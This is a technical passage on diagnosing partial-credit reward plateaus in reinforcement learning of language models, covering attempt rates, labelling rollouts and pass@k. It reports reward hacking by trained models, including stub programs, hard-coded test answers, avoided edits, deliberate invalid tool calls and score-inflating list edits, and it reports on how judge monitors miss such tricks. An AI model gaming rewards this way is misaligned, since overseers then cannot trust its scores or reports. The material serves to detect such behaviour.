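Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned the comparison of reward and success into a rule that a program can apply. Their agents are small neural networks that move around grid worlds, not language models. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote the reward function, which gave bonuses for intermediate steps. The agent trained on it for 500 attempts, a program checked the results against three rules, and the language model revised the reward function in response to any warnings. After up to three rounds, a new agent trained on the final version for 3,000 attempts.

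| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward without success | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 0.2 |
| Bonuses too weak | Mean reward and success rate both below 0.1 |
| Learning has stalled | Success rate between 0.1 and 0.7, and up by less than 0.05, after more than 1,000 attempts |

The first rule fits one of their cases very well. A reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so 25 steps added up to 0.5. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but reaching the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

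If success pays 1, the rule gives a warning when success is rare and m is above (0.5 − s)/(1 − s). That threshold is 0.5 when the agent never succeeds and falls to 0.375 as the success rate approaches 0.2. The rule considers only the level of the two numbers at one moment, so it can't distinguish an agent that walks in circles from one that has learned to fetch the key and is about to learn what the door is for. Wang and colleagues suspect that it gave false alarms of this sort. They removed one rule at a time and measured the success rate of the final agents, averaged over three runs:

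| Rules in use | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| Without "reward without success" | 95% | 100% |
| Without "bonuses too weak" | 64% | 100% |
| Without "learning has stalled" | 97% | 18% |

In KeyCorridor, another grid world with a key and a door, success rose from 71% to 100% without the first rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule's warnings had led the language model to spoil reward functions that were working. The third rule needs more than 1,000 attempts to fire and the trials had 500, so removing it did not change the procedure. Yet the last row shows that success in KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% without it. A gain of 29 points over three runs is therefore weak evidence of false alarms, because repeating the same procedure can move the result by 53 points.

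The tests of the thresholds have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1.0, success rose from 80% to 94% and then 99% in DoorKey-8×8, but fell from 74% to 53% and then 48% in KeyCorridor, with at most five runs per setting. Longer trials seemed to help in KeyCorridor, where success was 49% with 300 attempts, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, with three runs each. In DoorKey-8×8, 500 attempts did about as well as 800.

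The clearest false alarms came from simulated robots that had to run or hop. These tasks have no criterion for success, so the log recorded a success rate of zero while the reward was around 2,000. The rule fired in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The same warning would appear when training a language model if the flag for full solutions were faulty, so it is worth checking the scoring program before acting on the warning.

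These experiments measure how well an agent did after a language model had reacted to the warnings, not how often the warnings were correct. Much of the benefit may have come from general advice in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed the specific warnings but kept a fixed list of common mistakes, the agents reached 88% in DoorKey-8×8 and 71% in KeyCorridor, compared with 98% and 87% for the full system. Neither difference was statistically significant. The rule is therefore useful as a reason to read some rollouts, but there is no particular reason to use its thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2, especially for language models.

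### A reward of 0.6 with no correct answers

The previous section introduced an experiment by Clay and colleagues on a single competition problem, which is a good test of how to interpret such a gap in a language model. The problem is to count the integer pairs (x, y), with x and y between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, and someone who counts the origin twice gets 118.

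The partial-credit reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117. Otherwise, a second language model checked the rollout for five intermediate results worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, totaling 0.6. A final answer of 118 scored 0.6 regardless of the intermediate results. Rollouts lost points for repetitive reasoning and for not boxing the final answer. A rollout could therefore score at most 0.6 without solving the problem.

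Under this reward, the model that Clay and colleagues had trained away from the correct answer rose to a mean reward of about 0.6, with 0 correct answers in 128 samples. They interpreted the rise as the model relearning the solution by building on intermediate results. With s at zero, m must also have been about 0.6, so nearly every rollout was earning the maximum for a failed attempt. The policy may have relearned most of the derivation, or it may have learned to answer 118. The mean reward is the same in both cases, but counting how often each intermediate result and each final answer appears would distinguish them.

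Either way, the reward provided almost no further learning signal. Once every rollout in a group earns 0.6, learning can restart only if a rollout happens to produce 117. The 128 samples are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, so this could still happen. But the binary reward also failed, so there is no evidence of a partial-credit plateau.

The unmodified model went past this point under the same reward and ended with 92.2% correct answers. Here the reward curve alone would have been enough to spot the difference. Since c is 0.6, a mean reward above 0.6 is possible only with some full solutions, and a mean of 0.8 requires a full-solve rate of at least 50%. Plateaus are therefore easier to diagnose when the reward leaves a wide gap between the best failure and a full solution.

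Clay and colleagues gave later steps larger rewards because they were concerned that equal rewards, such as 0.15 per step, would let the policy stop after three steps with a good enough reward. Their results suggest that this precaution can work but doesn't always.

In their other task, reproducing a film quotation, the full-solve rate followed the partial score to very different degrees in different models:

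| Model | Exact matches before training | After training with a binary reward | After training with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

With the binary reward, Qwen2-7B's curve also stayed low and flat for about 40 steps before rising sharply to nearly 1. By contrast, Qwen3-8B produced no exact match in 10,000 samples before training, which puts its starting rate below about 0.03%, and neither reward raised that rate.

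### Plotting one curve against the other

Two curves with different scales are hard to compare by eye. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, have a plot for a related purpose, which is to check whether the reward on held-out problems keeps up with the reward in training. They first convert each curve to a measure of progress:

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

R₀ is the starting reward and R∞ is the level at which the curve flattens out, both taken from a fitted curve. Progress therefore goes from 0 to 1 regardless of the curve's height. Held-out progress is then plotted against training progress. A run follows the diagonal if the two rise together and falls below it if held-out reward lags behind.

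Ghosh and colleagues tried this on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on grade-school math with a binary reward. They used groups of 4 or 16, with two runs per setting. With groups of 4, two of the models fell well below the diagonal, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking, where the policy exploits features of the training reward that don't carry over. But they evaluated only every 100 steps, and for those two models the fitted curves matched the held-out data poorly when groups were small. Since R₀ and R∞ come from those fits, some of the gap may be an artefact of the poor fit.

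They also plot the ratio of the two curves' slopes over a moving window to show when the curves diverge. Late in training, this ratio fluctuates sharply because the training curve is nearly flat, so its slope, the denominator, is close to zero.

The same plot is unreliable with the partial score on one axis and the full-solve rate on the other. If the full-solve rate never leaves zero, R∞ equals R₀ and the formula divides zero by zero, so the plot fails in the case of interest. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% and stops, the formula counts this as complete progress, and the run can look as healthy as one that reaches 90%.

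The diagonal is also the wrong standard because a healthy run can lie far below it. Suppose a problem has ten tests and the policy passes each with probability q, independently of the others. The mean pass rate is q, but the full-solve rate is q¹⁰, which is 0.1% at q = 0.5, 5.6% at 0.75, 35% at 0.9 and 100% at 1. When a run that goes from q = 0.5 to 1 is halfway there in mean pass rate, it has made only about 6% of its progress in full solutions.

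A plot without the normalisation avoids these problems. It has m on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical axis, with a logarithmic scale for s and a separate curve for each difficulty band. Where a batch has no full solutions, the plot shows the upper limit of 3/n instead of zero. The horizontal axis uses m rather than the mean reward because the mean reward includes s, so the two would rise together even if the failed attempts never improved. The run from the first table moves straight to the right if only its partial solutions improve and straight up if only its full-solve rate does.

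A healthy run may well move right for a long time before it turns upwards, as the ten-test example does, so early movement to the right is not a concern. A run is in trouble at the right-hand edge, where m is close to c and s is still too low to measure. Failed attempts there already earn nearly all the partial credit they can, so the partial score has almost nothing left to reward.

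## Counting attempts at complete solutions

When failed rollouts earn nearly all the partial credit they can, the policy may be attempting complete solutions and falling just short, or it may have stopped attempting them and learned to produce output that reliably earns partial credit. Both behaviors can produce the same score, so someone has to read the rollouts and count how many attempt a complete solution.

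If a is the attempt rate and q is the share of attempts that succeed, the full-solve rate is

s = a · q

A policy that attempts the whole problem in 80% of its rollouts and succeeds in 2% of those attempts has a full-solve rate of 1.6%. If its attempt rate drops to 10%, its full-solve rate drops to 0.2%, even though it still succeeds in 2% of its attempts. If the policy can't solve the problem, its success rate per attempt is zero, so its full-solve rate is zero however often it attempts the whole problem.

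### Why a policy stops trying

Suppose a coding agent has repaired most of a program and has a score of 0.7. It can stop there or attempt a full fix. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, breaks something and lowers the score to 0.4 with probability 0.5, and otherwise changes nothing.

| | Probability | Partial-credit reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix works | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
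| The fix breaks things | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Nothing changes | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average if the agent tries | | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| If the agent stops | | 0.7 | 0 |

With partial credit, attempting a complete solution has a lower expected reward than stopping at a partial one, so training makes attempts rarer. Under the binary reward, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.1 and stopping earns 0, so any group that contains a success pushes the policy towards attempting complete solutions.

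Suppose the agent has a score of h, and a fix would raise it to 1 with probability p, lower it to l with probability b, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Trying the fix raises the expected score only if p(1 − h) > b(h − l). In the example, success adds 0.3 and breakage subtracts 0.3, so the fix must be more likely to work than to break something.

The result depends on the environment and the reward. If the agent can restore the earlier version after a failed fix, trying is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, more than stopping. Smaller partial rewards also favor trying. The reward in *Bench2Robust* (2026), a project on training agents that use software tools, multiplies the completed share of the required actions by 0.3 if the agent doesn't finish the task. Without its penalties for long or repetitive episodes, stopping in the example would be worth 0.21 and trying about 0.24.

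Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into this problem with a model already in use. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, part of the model's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. The team noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling, and changed the reward. They don't report how often the missing edits would have worked, so the fall shows that the model was avoiding attempts but not how many solutions it missed as a result.

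GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors, provide better evidence on that point. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write kernels that replace parts of a reference program and make it faster. A correct answer scored 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, and an incorrect one scored 0. A model could score about 2 by replacing only one trivial operation. A more ambitious kernel that made the program 1.2 times as fast would score 2.2, so it was worth trying only if it came out correct more than 91% of the time, assuming the trivial version always worked.

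During training, the share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast flattened after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. They could measure it without reading any code, by profiling the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels. That share was 0.014% in one lazy answer and 86.15% in a more ambitious one.

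They first suspected unstable training, but stabilising it didn't raise the stricter measure. They then added the profiler's percentage to the reward, as a number between 0 and 1, and filtered out most training samples where it was low, which raised the stricter measure substantially. With the new reward, an answer that is 1.2 times as fast and has an 86% share is worth trying if it is correct at least about 65% of the time. The rise in the stricter measure under a different reward is good evidence of a partial-credit plateau.

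### Five labels

Few tasks come with a profiler that can measure attempts, so in most cases a person or a language model has to label the rollouts. Five labels cover most of what a policy does:

| Label | Code | Mathematics | Multi-turn agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempt | Uses a method meant to give the right output for every allowed input, even if it has bugs | Works towards the final answer through a derivation that covers every case | Takes actions aimed at every requirement, even if it later undoes them |
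| Partial by design | Handles only small inputs, special cases or some of the requirements | Derives a lemma or a special case and stops | Finishes the easy subtasks and leaves the rest |
| Hard-coded or stub | Prints a constant or stored test answers | States an answer without deriving it | Submits a guess or a placeholder |
| Gave up | Contains no program | Says that it can't solve the problem | Ends the episode, or asks the user for help it doesn't need |
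| Cut off | A limit ends the rollout before the program is complete | A limit ends the rollout during the derivation | A limit ends the rollout while the agent is still working |

The attempt rate is the number of full attempts divided by the total number of labelled rollouts. Cut-off rollouts make it uncertain, since some would have become full attempts. If 40 of 100 rollouts are full attempts and 30 are cut off, the attempt rate is between 40% and 70%. You can identify the cut-off rollouts from the stopping reason in the log, without reading the rollouts themselves.

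In mathematics, a labeller can't tell whether a rollout attempted a complete solution just by looking for a final answer. The policy may have guessed the answer, and a rollout without one may still have been an attempt. Fu and colleagues designed a reward that gives credit for each new intermediate result, so a rollout can earn credit for a lemma it never uses. The labeller has to check whether the derivation continues towards the answer.

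With agents, the label should describe the whole trajectory, because the final output can hide both a failed attempt and a lack of effort. An agent that tries a full fix, breaks the program and restores the old version ends up with the same files as one that never tried. Verma trained a tool-using agent with partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one, and the agent improved by guessing better rather than by searching better. Counting each guess as an attempt would have given an attempt rate of 100%. To count as a full attempt, a rollout should include the searches that the question requires.

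"By design" refers to what the answer contains, since nobody can observe what the policy intended. The annotators for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, similarly judged only what was recorded in the execution log.

Giving up can also be the right decision. *Bench2Robust* includes tasks that can't be completed, where the agent should stop once it has tried every possible route. The attempt rate should therefore count only problems with a reference solution that passes the tests.

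### Credit for programs that don't try

Stubs are most attractive when any program that runs earns a reward. Under the 0.2 reward in the *Agnostics* experiment, a stub earned 0.2 every time, while a serious attempt that crashed or timed out earned nothing. If a serious attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes or times out with probability e, its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − e). This exceeds 0.2 only if p is greater than e/4. If half of all serious attempts crash or time out, they must succeed more than 12.5% of the time to earn more than stubs on average.

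The model often announced a "draft" answer before writing a stub. *Agnostics* also describes a variant that rewarded passing the public tests, the examples shown in the problem statement. The models were very likely to exploit both rewards, for example by writing empty programs or hard-coding the answers to the public tests.

The models trained with the 0.2 reward fully solved fewer held-out problems, but the developers didn't count the stubs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from a lower attempt rate.

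Some rewards give a stub far more credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes one that gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints "0" gets at least 0.6, while a serious attempt that crashes gets 0.2.

A script can find many of these stubs by running each program on several inputs with different correct answers and flagging the program if its output never changes. To find hard-coded answers to the public tests, the script can change the public examples slightly and check whether the program still gets them right.

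### Which rollouts to label

About 100 rollouts per checkpoint are enough to detect a large fall in the attempt rate. With that many, the 95% margin of error on each rate is at most about 10 percentage points. For a fall from 80% to 60% between two checkpoints, the margin on the difference is about 12 points. Five checkpoints usually cover the important stages: the starting policy, the steepest part of the rise in partial score, the point where it levels off, the middle of the flat stretch, and the latest checkpoint.

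These margins assume independent rollouts, but rollouts on the same problem tend to be similar. It's therefore better to label one rollout from each of 100 problems, and to use the same problems at every checkpoint so that a change in the mix of problems isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour.

The sample also needs to cover all score levels. Failed full attempts often score worse than safe partial solutions, so someone who reads only the best-scoring rollouts will miss them. On the other hand, a simple random sample may contain almost nothing but the favoured partial solution. Sampling each score band separately solves this, as long as each band then counts in proportion to its share of all rollouts. For example:

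| Score band | Share of all rollouts | Labelled | Full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the common partial score | 15% | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| At the common partial score | 80% | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Above it | 5% | 30 | 21 (70%) |

Full attempts make up 43 of the 100 labelled rollouts, but weighting each band by its share of all rollouts gives an attempt rate of 0.15 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 20.5%. The unweighted figure is higher because the sample oversamples the two rare bands.

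The sample should also include rollouts that the training set-up discards. Cursor's set-up originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An attempt rate based only on the rollouts used for training would not have shown this behavior.

### When the failures change but the solve rate doesn't

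A higher attempt rate doesn't guarantee more full solutions, because q can fall as a rises. Something like this happened in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), where Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, with binary rewards that used different subsets of the tests. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, so a slow brute-force program could earn the full reward. The strictest reward used all the tests. They then evaluated every model on complete test suites from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems.

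They repeated the training three times for some of the rewards, with these average results:

| | Trained on tests with inputs under 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems: program exceeds the time or memory limit | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Hard problems: program gives a wrong answer or crashes | 37.5% | 49.0% |
| All problems: solved | 61.7% | 61.6% |

The stricter reward halved the number of programs that ran out of time or memory, but wrong answers and crashes became more common. Zheng and colleagues compared the loosest and strictest rewards problem by problem and found that 43.7% of the failures from time or memory limits turned into wrong answers or crashes. This is probably because the strictly trained models tried efficient algorithms more often and got them wrong.

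A run that produces many slow programs can look like one whose policy has converged on partial solutions, even though a stricter reward wouldn't help the model solve more problems. Zheng and colleagues also tried partial credit, giving a sixth of the reward for each level of test size that a program passed. The reward curve became smoother, but the model solved no more problems than with a binary reward.

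Exceeding the time limit is only a rough sign of a partial solution. When Zheng and colleagues gave such programs 100 times as long, between 16% and 40% passed every test, depending on the training set-up. A language model then checked the programs that still didn't finish, and a person checked those where the model's verdicts conflicted. After these checks, the team reclassified 5% to 32% of the original cases as incorrect programs, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

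An example from Zheng and colleagues shows why a labeller shouldn't dismiss a solution just because it uses brute force. The problem was to work out where a set of falling bars comes to rest. A model trained only on small tests solved it in all five tries. In the rollout they reproduce, it switched from an efficient method that kept failing to simulating the fall directly. The model trained on all tests failed all five times, and in its reproduced rollout it used all six of its tool calls on versions of the efficient method. A program that passes every test should count as a full attempt, unless it has hard-coded the answers.

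### Using a language model as the labeller

Labelling 500 rollouts by hand is slow, so most teams will want a language model to do it. The hardest part is distinguishing a policy that exploits the reward from one that tries honestly and fails. Kezendirane tested this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) with an agent that had to check delivery records for a list of orders. Its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked as complete. The agent could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders as complete without checking them.

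Kezendirane replayed every episode to establish what the agent had done. Of 60 episodes, 14 contained an attempted exploit and 35 were honest failures. The judges saw the full log and a summary of suspicious changes, and used one of two prompts. The narrow prompt defined manipulation as exactly those two tricks, while the broad prompt covered anything that raised the score without real progress.

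| Judge | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the smaller model, changing the prompt mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. The more capable model did better, but with only 14 exploits, its AUC of 0.80 could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.93. The two rules, which checked directly for the known tricks, beat every model.

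The judges had more trouble when the agent added easy extra orders to the list and completed them, a trick that neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes under either prompt, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. The Llama model, given the narrow prompt and no summary of changes, flagged all 25 episodes, and it flagged none of 25 similar honest failures. But in every explanation, it wrongly said that the agent had removed required orders.

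These results come from one artificial task, and stronger models may do better. Still, the results suggest using scripts for known kinds of stub and asking the language model factual questions about the rest, such as which inputs a program handles. A fixed rule can then turn the answers into a label. Kezendirane didn't test this approach, but Gemini was better at describing the unfamiliar trick than at judging it.

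People should check a sample of the labels, whatever method produced them. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of agents whose tools return false results, had two annotators independently review 200 trajectories and did not use the results to tune its automatic scorer. In an earlier check of 120 trajectories, the annotators saw neither the scorer's labels nor the model's name. Annotators of training rollouts also shouldn't see the checkpoint or the reward, because someone who expects the number of attempts to fall may start to see fewer of them.

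The check should report accuracy for each label separately. In an audit for *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue systems, one of the developers agreed with 94.0% of 2,880 decisions by a language model, but agreement was only 81.6% on whether a system's unprompted suggestion was helpful. A high average could similarly hide poor accuracy on whether an answer is partial by design.

With the error rates known, the attempt rate can be corrected. If the judge labels a share h of the real full attempts as full attempts, along with a share f of all other rollouts, and reports an attempt rate of o, then the true rate is

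a = (o − f) / (h − f)

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a real fall from 80% to 20% shows up as a fall from 76% to 34%. Constant error rates like these make a trend look smaller but can't create one.

If a judge's errors change during training, they can create a false trend. *Agnostics* used a language model to label the bugs in programs written in OCaml, a less common programming language. After training, syntax errors had fallen from 55% to 35% of programs, but logic flaws had risen from 18% to 25%. *Agnostics* attributes the rise to the judge's difficulty in assessing the logic of programs full of syntax errors, so that training exposed flaws that were already there. A judge that counts attempts could be misled in the same way, so its error rates need checking at both early and late checkpoints.

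### What a fall in the attempt rate shows

A fall from a clearly higher level is strong evidence that training has taught the policy to stop trying, since the same model used to attempt the same problems. Whether this is a plateau depends on what happened to the earlier attempts:

| Attempt rate | Success of attempts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Some early attempts succeeded | A partial-credit plateau |
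| Falls | No attempt ever succeeded | A plateau or genuine difficulty |
| Stays high | No attempt ever succeeds | Genuine difficulty, too little training or a faulty scoring program |
| Low from the start | Too few attempts to tell | Unclear |

Partial credit can also train a policy to stop attempting complete solutions to a problem it cannot solve, whereas a binary reward does not push the policy either way if every attempt fails. So if these attempts decline only under partial credit, the reward caused the decline, but the attempts might never have succeeded.

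Early checkpoints give the best estimate of q, the success rate per attempt, because attempts are common then. If the policy attempted the problem in 800 of its first 1,000 rollouts and succeeded 16 times, then 2% of attempts worked and the reward was suppressing a useful behavior. If all 800 failed, q was probably below 0.4%, though the policy might still succeed with more training. Comparing the failed programs with a reference solution can show whether any came close.

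Later estimates of q can be too high if the policy stops attempting complete solutions to the harder problems, so it's best to calculate q separately for each difficulty band.

An attempt rate that was low from the start is weak evidence about the reward. The model may have learned to write cautious answers before this training began, or the prompt may lead it to give partial answers.

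## Measuring success over many samples and the variety of solutions

The full-solve rate and the attempt rate are averages over problems. Both can stay level while the policy gets better at some problems and stops solving others. Detecting those losses requires sampling each problem many times and checking whether any rollout succeeds. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled rollouts is a full solution. When k is 1, it equals the full-solve rate.

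### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for one problem, the practitioner draws n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are full solutions. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no full solution. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k rollouts picked at random from the n all fail. With 16 rollouts and 2 full solutions, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. Using 2/16 as the success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 2/16)⁴ gives 41%. Li and colleagues point out that this simpler method systematically underestimates pass@k.

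Verma recommends drawing many rollouts once and computing pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 from the same set. If only k rollouts are drawn per problem, each problem contributes either 0 or 1 to pass@k, which makes the estimate noisy. The groups logged during training already provide estimates for any k up to the group size, without further sampling.

The average over problems has to come last. Suppose a set has 100 problems, and before training the policy solves each of them with probability 0.05. After training, it solves ten of them with probability 0.6 and never solves the other 90:

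| k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 19% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 56% | 10% |
| 64 | 96% | 10% |

The full-solve rate rose even though the policy could no longer solve 90 of the 100 problems. Pooling all the rollouts after training gives a success rate of 6%. Calculating pass@16 from that rate gives 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or 63%, but the true pass@16 is 10%.

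If pass@1 and pass@16 both rise from one checkpoint to the next, the policy is solving more of the set. If pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls, as in the example, the policy is becoming more reliable on some problems and losing others. If pass@16 falls while pass@1 stays flat, it is losing problems and gaining little. In the last two cases, the starting model could sometimes solve the lost problems, so they were not simply too hard for it, but these metrics don't show what caused the loss.

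### The same models under both rewards

Li and colleagues used pass@k to compare binary and pass-rate rewards. They trained three models with the set-up described earlier, 768 steps and 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. They also trained one of the models with reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), an algorithm that compares each rollout with the mean of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They then drew 16 programs for each of 403 held-out problems:

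| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The choice of reward made little difference to pass@1, except in Qwen3-4B. At pass@16, the pass-rate reward scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in every row. A plateau on some problems would produce a gap in this direction, but chance could also explain it.

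The four gaps at pass@16 don't clearly exceed noise. For the first row, Li and colleagues counted which of the 403 problems each model solved at least once. The two models agreed on 380 problems, the binary-reward model alone solved 15, and the pass-rate model alone solved 8. If each of the 23 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The split would have to be at least 17 to 6 to reach the conventional 5% threshold. Different random seeds could add further variation, and Li and colleagues don't report repeat runs. All four gaps point the same way, but four coin tosses all match one time in eight, and the four comparisons share test problems, so they aren't independent.

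The training problems are more informative because there are more of them. In the first configuration, the two runs had the same outcome on 97% of these problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. Each of the other 97 was solved by only one run, with a split of 52 to 45. The binary run therefore solved only about 6% of the roughly 800 problems that the pass-rate run failed, and some of those successes may have been luck. The problems that only the binary run solved are the only candidates for a partial-credit plateau that this comparison can identify. The rest of the pass-rate run's failures may be on problems that are too hard, or on problems that need a reward neither run used.

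The timing of the comparison also matters. Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the binary reward caught up. Someone who compared the runs at an early checkpoint would have concluded that partial credit worked better. Giving more weight to harder tests didn't help either. With that weighting, the first model reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16.

These results come from competition-style programming problems, and Li and colleagues kept all other settings fixed instead of tuning them for each reward. The results still show that training on partial credit can run for hundreds of steps without producing a widespread plateau.

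### Binary rewards also narrow pass@k

A fall in pass@k during a partial-credit run is weak evidence against partial credit, because binary rewards produce the same fall. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained on correctness alone with the models they started from. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

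The distribution of success rates changed in much the same way as in the 100-problem example. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more problems that it solved on nearly every attempt and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, but it also had more that it never solved. Anyone who saw this in a partial-credit run could easily blame the reward.

At large k, some correct answers to math problems may be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest 2024 AIME problems each model solved. They found at least one valid derivation for 5 of 6 problems solved by the starting model and 4 of 6 solved by the trained one. Guessing is much less likely to be a problem with programs, which have to pass every test.

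Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and doesn't teach it new reasoning. Later work disputes that conclusion, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also observed the fall in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of math problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two held-out benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

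Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to updates on problems that the policy can already solve. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, the policy's success rate on it is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the policy's favourite answers. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 ended above its starting level on the difficult benchmarks. They scored each failed rollout −1, and these rollouts still affected the parameters, unlike in standard GRPO.

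Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems showed only the net loss, so for diagnosis it is better to list the problems without a success at each checkpoint than to track pass@k alone. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) calls these problems "k-rollout unsolvable".

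Some of the movement on and off that list will be due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 rollouts, so it can join or leave the list even if the policy hasn't changed. Drawing two separate sets of 256 rollouts from the same checkpoint shows how much movement to expect from sampling alone. On a small benchmark, a change in just a few problems can also move the score by several percentage points. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, GRPO reduced pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

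The fall in pass@k isn't always permanent. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained GURU-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with binary rewards on problems from six domains. They tracked pass@k on three benchmarks: competition math, visual puzzles and predicting what programs do. Up to step 160, the end of the first pass through the data, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k dropped sharply. After that, both rose slowly, so a run stopped at step 160 would have shown only the drop in pass@k.

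The pattern also depended on the task and the size of the model. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model caught up with GURU-7B at k = 64, but the 32-billion-parameter starting model never caught up with its trained version. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rarer in the starting models' training data, both trained models solved problems that the starting models couldn't with the same number of samples.

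*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the cases without such gains to problems with no correct rollout, which give the model no learning signal. It argues that training needs some outside structure before it can extend what the model can solve. Partial credit is one attempt to provide that structure, and it can fail by leading to a plateau.

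### Comparing with a binary-reward run

Because narrowing is so common, a partial-credit run is best compared with a binary-reward run that starts from the same model and uses the same problems. If pass@16 falls from 56% to 40% with partial credit and to 42% with the binary reward, 14 of the 16 points are narrowing that happens without partial credit, and only about 2 could be due to it. If pass@16 instead stays at 56% in the binary run and in repeat runs, partial credit is the likely cause of the fall.

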